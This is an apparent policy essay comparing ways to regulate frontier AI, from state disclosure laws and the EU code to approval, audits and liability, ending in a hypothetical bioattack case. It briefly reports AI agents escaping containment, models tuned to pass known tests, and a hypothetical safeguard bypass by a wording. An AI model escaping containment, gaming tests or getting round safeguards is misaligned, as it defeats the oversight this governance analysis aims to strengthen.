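In California, New York and Illinois, each AI developer writes most of the standard it is judged by, whereas accounting boards write accounting rules and the FAA decides what counts as a catastrophic failure. The EU's Code of Practice is better because independent experts drafted it, but it still lets developers propose how much risk is acceptable.

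Outsiders now have more material to draw on than they did in 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares American state bills, European rules and companies' own frameworks, and describes them as broadly similar but different in their definitions and scope.

The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model. No American statute gives an official that power on safety grounds. However, the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's unpublished framework for frontier models is voluntary in name only. If so, officials may already be able to hold up a release.

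Developers also let a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models before release, as OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* notes. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner supports this arrangement over licensing. It describes CAISI as an "early alert system", but such a system is useful only if whoever receives its alerts can act on them.

### Do mistakes surface, and can people survive them?

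By late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI, a research institute on AI law. But these disclosures depended heavily on the organisations themselves. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May involving RubyGems, a software distribution service. The company also had not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the law requires may be partly to blame. The Australian government did not hear about the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

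When an airliner crashes, independent investigators have a right to the wreckage. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI let it in.

The harm done while learning from mistakes also matters. Suppose a drug approval procedure misses a serious flaw in one product in 20, and doctors notice the pattern after 20 injuries. That averages one injury per approved product (0.05 × 20). Now suppose the first failure of another kind of product injures 10,000 people at once. To keep the average at one injury, its approval procedure could miss a serious flaw in only one product in 10,000, which is 500 times less often than the drug procedure.

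Most AI mistakes, such as bad legal advice or faulty code, do limited damage, and the developer can fix the model. Frontier AI laws address catastrophes that could cause mass casualties, and a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make it work. So procedural compliance may well be adequate for ordinary harms from frontier models, but the case for relying on it to prevent mass casualties is weak.

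### The case for disclosure first

Supporters of the state laws accept that disclosure is only a beginning. AEI, a conservative think tank, would begin with mandatory transparency because AI develops too quickly for detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting too long. It proposes that companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and that public bodies check their claims. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written for Governor Newsom after he vetoed SB 1047.

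If a legislature had written a fixed set of AI research tests into law in 2024, every leading model might score near the maximum by now, and officials would learn little from the results. A published framework can change as fast as the models do. It also gives outsiders a specific claim to check, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report.

But fast change is a reason to avoid detailed rules, and a general duty such as "do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk" does not go out of date when a test becomes too easy. Courts still use the standard of reasonable care that Judge Hand applied to tugs without radios. If prescribed steps go out of date quickly, that supports a broad safety standard at least as much as it supports letting companies prescribe their own steps.

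The evidence dilemma has also changed since 2024. Ziosi and colleagues themselves say that risks once thought hypothetical have become serious and documented, and that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". Their approach most needs an agreed point at which the law requires more than disclosure, because without one there will always be a reason to gather more evidence. A legislature could set that point in advance, for example by requiring outside approval once two independent evaluators find that a model gives novices substantial help with a weapon.

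Another response to fast change, published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), is to regulate each large developer as a whole instead of its individual models. This would suit risks that arise before a model's release, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

### The case for a substantive standard

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants the law to judge whether a company's promises are good enough. It points out that under SB 53 a developer can promise very little and then revise the promise. ARI also notes that SB 53 itself doesn't require a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already in use. The developer has to act only if its own framework commits it to. ARI also wants federal experts to have emergency powers, because ordinary rule-making could be too slow to address the danger.

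ARI cites the original version of New York's RAISE Act, with its ban on unreasonably risky releases, as a better model. It adds that federal agencies should be able to set minimum standards drawn from the best commitments companies have already made. In SaferAI's ratings, a developer that combined the best existing practice on every point would score about three times as high as the median company. A minimum built this way would be practical because at least one company would already have accepted each requirement.

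The hardest question is how much risk to accept. Every company scored badly on defining this, so an agency would still have to answer it itself.

An agency would also need people who can do the checking. The California Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups have called the current AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", in a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). ARI agrees about the shortage but draws the opposite conclusion, arguing in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that government must do the job until a private market develops and must always be able to step in when private auditors fail.

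### An FDA or an FAA for AI

The best-known analysis of drug-style approval for AI is *An FDA for AI?* (2024) by Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell. They define approval as minimum experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They thought a simple copy of the FDA would fit frontier AI badly. Unlike a pill, a model changes after approval when somebody retrains it or connects it to new tools, so it is hard to say what the regulator has approved. The possible harms are so uncertain that nobody can list everything a trial should measure. Harm may also spread from one system to others, and many companies take part in building and using a system. Carpenter and Ezell still expected approval to become more workable with better tests and experience with other kinds of AI rules.

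*Certified Safe*, published later in 2024, is more hopeful and proposes a process that borrows from aircraft certification. A developer would need permission to begin a very large training run, and would have to show its security measures and estimate how the model's capabilities would develop. During training, the regulator would list requirements for that model, and the developer would propose an experiment to test each one. The regulator would check the results before release and attach conditions to the model's use.

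Stepwise permission answers some of Carpenter and Ezell's concerns, because the regulator would be involved before a dangerous model existed and could set conditions that cover later changes. But *Certified Safe* lists two unsolved problems close to their main worry: writing a complete set of requirements, and designing experiments that reliably show whether a model meets them. An approval agency would immediately give outsiders control of the criteria and the power to refuse approval, without making the tests any better at predicting safety.

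The FDA's history suggests that an agency should not wait for better tests. Congress gave the FDA power to review the safety of new drugs in 1938, 24 years before requiring well-controlled trials of whether they worked. Once an official could reject their evidence, companies had a strong reason to improve it. The comparison is limited because no test for whether a model will help plan an attack is as simple as the toxicity test that would have revealed the poison in Massengill's medicine.

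Support for approval has grown since then. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June 2026 that AI regulation should be modeled on agencies like the FAA. The committee's analysis of SB 813 quotes his view that the release of models that fail high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed". He wanted outside tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Support from the head of a leading developer is some evidence that the industry could accept such a system, although a rich company can also benefit from requirements that smaller rivals struggle to meet.

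In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) considers it broadly feasible to regulate how people use AI within a country, but argues that structural features of development at the global frontier weaken the usual methods. National borders are one difficulty. The FDA can ignore a bad drug sold only abroad, but a dangerous model running abroad can attack American computers. Approval at home therefore leaves part of the risk untouched, though it may still be useful for the many leading models trained in the United States.

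Official approval could also do harm if people trusted it more than the tests justified. In *Riegel*, the FDA's approval of a catheter prevented an injured patient from suing its manufacturer. An AI statute could avoid this result by stating that approval does not block lawsuits.

### Box-ticking and impossible standards

Critics of procedural standards warn that companies will complete the required steps and stop thinking about safety. The Kemeny Commission found a similar problem in the nuclear industry before Three Mile Island. Developers may also train their models to do well on a known test, which makes the test less informative without making the model safer.

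Outcome standards can also decay into box-ticking, as when the Nimrod safety case became a paperwork exercise. A reader who wants to find the flaw and has the power to act on it seems to protect against this. A procedure that outside testers can change without notice may prompt more thought than a safety case that no one seriously challenges.

Whether a developer could meet an outcome standard depends on the limit and the confidence required. Critics say that no developer could meet one, so such standards would stop every release, and this is true of some versions. If a law demanded strong evidence that a model's yearly risk of killing 1,000 people was below 1 in 10 million, no honest developer of a frontier model could apply. Other limits could be met. The safeguarded model in the example, which adds 0.002 successful biological attacks a year, would meet a limit of 0.01 attacks a year but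 fail a limit of 0.001. If experts had underestimated the number of attempts by a factor of ten, the true figure would be 0.02, above both limits. So the regulator would also have to decide how large a margin for error to demand.

Developers can operate more easily under a vaguer standard. The EU requires them to mitigate systemic risks but does not specify how far, and the leading American companies have kept releasing models since the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. This is weak evidence because no court has yet ruled on what the duty requires. Still, no developer has to prove that nothing will go wrong. A law can stop some releases without stopping all of them, and a safety standard that could never stop a release would have little purpose.

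### Procedure as a minimum

Legislators can combine the two kinds of duty. The simplest way is to require a procedure and add a general duty on top of it, as the final text of SB 1047 did. Developers then know the minimum they must do, but they must also deal with any danger they learn of that the procedure does not cover. They cannot be certain when they have done enough. This is a real drawback, but it mostly affects companies with reason to suspect that their tests missed something.

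A rebuttable presumption gives developers more protection. If a developer has followed an approved procedure, the court assumes that it took reasonable care. An injured person can overturn this assumption by showing, for instance, that the company knew of a danger the procedure did not cover. Reactor owners get similar protection when they meet the NRC's regulations. Judge Bazelon's worry about that arrangement applies here too, because victims of an AI disaster may lack the money and documents to rebut the presumption. A fair version would give them access to the developer's test records.

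How strongly a court presumes care from compliance should depend on how well the procedure predicts safety. A court has good reason to presume care when a developer follows a procedure that outsiders wrote and that has a long record of preventing accidents. Current AI safety tests lack such a record, so for now it makes more sense to treat compliance as one piece of evidence, as negligence law already does.

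### Grading the audit

Illinois will require audits of frontier developers but does not specify how confident the auditor must be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to fill this kind of gap. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. This level matches the best current practice, and the paper treats it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, auditors use more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and look more broadly at how the company manages risk. The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

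Only at AAL-4 could auditors be sure that the company had not deceived them about something important. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, so every AI audit for the next few years will depend partly on the company's honesty.

A higher assurance level makes the auditor's conclusion more reliable, whatever it is. An AAL-2 audit could establish with some confidence that a developer had followed a weak framework. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own measures of safety as well as check the company's claims. They also want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. If an auditor approved a model's safeguards and the developer then connected the model to new tools, the approval would lapse.

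Several contributors work for organisations that test frontier models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably gain from more demand for audits. But the proposal also includes a check on auditors, a body modelled on the PCAOB that could withdraw their accreditation.

Some recent proposals would bring audits closer to judging safety. Under the bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan drafted in June, licensed auditors would assess whether a developer's framework and risk reduction were adequate, as well as whether it had complied, according to the committee's analysis. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes letting developers choose accredited firms for routine checks but having the government assign auditors for others. Auditors that a company chooses have more reason to please it than assigned auditors do, a problem that financial auditing still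 has not fully solved.

California's SB 813 had become a two-tier scheme by mid-2026. A state commission would write a minimum standard, based on compliance with existing law, and an advanced standard, under which auditors would ask whether a system's risk was appropriate given its purpose and possible harms. The advanced standard comes close to demonstrated safety, but the scheme was voluntary. CalChamber objected that seven commissioners could not have enough expertise to set standards for medicine, transport, finance and everything else. That criticism is fair for a commission covering all of AI but weaker for a body concerned only with frontier models.

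### Requirements that rise with capability

An aircraft-style approval process would be wasteful for a model with very limited abilities. A law could instead start with publication, add outside testing when a model reaches expert level in a dangerous field, and require approval of a full safety case when the model could give a novice decisive help. Strict rules would then apply to few models, and legislators could agree on them before any particular company stood to lose from them.

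The main weakness of a procedural standard is that it can be hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's research speed-up in August was so close to its threshold of 2 that the company and METR interpreted much the same data differently. A law can reduce this problem by requiring the developer to show, with a margin for error, that its model is below the threshold, so that uncertain cases get more scrutiny.

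California legislators introduced two bills on 7 December 2026 that would move the state in this direction, though neither has yet become law. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes both. AB 1 would strengthen SB 53 by placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations and treating AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk. SB 27 would limit how much computing power developers could spend on AI research, with limits the government could change over time, and make them wait before using a new model for that research. Mowshowitz supports both bills but expects good objections to SB 27, which he says could seriously slow progress.

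### One disaster under different standards

Suppose a model passes every test in its developer's framework. It scores below the danger threshold on questions about pathogens, and outside testers spend 300 hours trying and failing to defeat its safeguards. The developer announces that the risk is low and releases the model. Four months later, a small group finds a wording that gets past the safeguards, has 50 copies of the model work together on a plan, and uses the plan to kill 400 people.

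Before the release, a researcher at the company wrote a memo warning that the tests used only one copy at a time. Testing 50 copies together would have cost $2 million. Managers read the memo and went ahead because the framework did not include such tests.

The table takes each standard by itself, and compares this case with one in which nobody anywhere had thought of the danger.

| Standard | Who is answerable, given the memo? | Who is answerable if nobody had thought of the danger? | What might it have prevented? |
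|---|---|---|---|
| Run prescribed tests | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing |
| Publish and follow a framework, with or without a compliance audit | The developer, if it had no reasonable basis for calling the risk low | Nobody | The researcher or an auditor might have raised the alarm, but no official could have blocked the release for being unsafe |
| Liability shield for following one's own protocol | The developer, only if the memo shows recklessness | Nobody | Very little |
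| Rebuttable presumption of care | The developer, if the victims obtain the memo | Probably nobody | The release, if fear of a lawsuit led managers to run the extra tests |
| Reasonable care | Probably the developer | Probably nobody | The same |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Probably the developer | Unclear, unless the law says whether unknown dangers count | The release, if officials learned of the memo and went to court |
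| Official approval of a safety case | The developer, if it hid the memo; otherwise the regulator has to explain its decision | The regulator has to explain its decision | The release, if the regulator insisted on the extra tests |
| Strict liability | The developer | The developer | The release, if the developer expected to pay and looked harder for dangers |

Under ordinary negligence law, the memo shows that the danger was foreseeable and how much the precaution would have cost. At $13 million per life, the attack cost $5.2 billion. Under Hand's formula, skipping the $2 million tests was negligent if they would have lowered the chance of the attack by more than 1 in 2,600. The families' lawyers could make a strong case that the tests would have done so. Under the state disclosure laws alone, the same memo could lead to a penalty of about $1 million for a misleading statement, and the families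 would get nothing.

The standards also differ in who has to ask about the memo. An auditor checking compliance might read it and still report that the developer had followed its framework. A regulator reviewing a safety case would ask for known reasons to doubt the argument, and the developer would have to disclose the memo or hide it. If the developer disclosed it, a competent official could refuse to approve the model until someone had tested 50 copies together. No other standard gives anyone outside the company such a direct chance to act before the attack.

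If nobody had thought of the danger, the regulator would probably have approved the model too. Strict liability would make the developer compensate the families as far as its money allowed, but it would have prevented the 400 deaths only if the prospect of paying had made the developer search more widely for dangers. Otherwise, the best chance of saving those people would have come after release. A developer that watched for many copies working together on pathogens might have cut the group off during those four months, provided that it ran the model on its own computers and had not published the weights.
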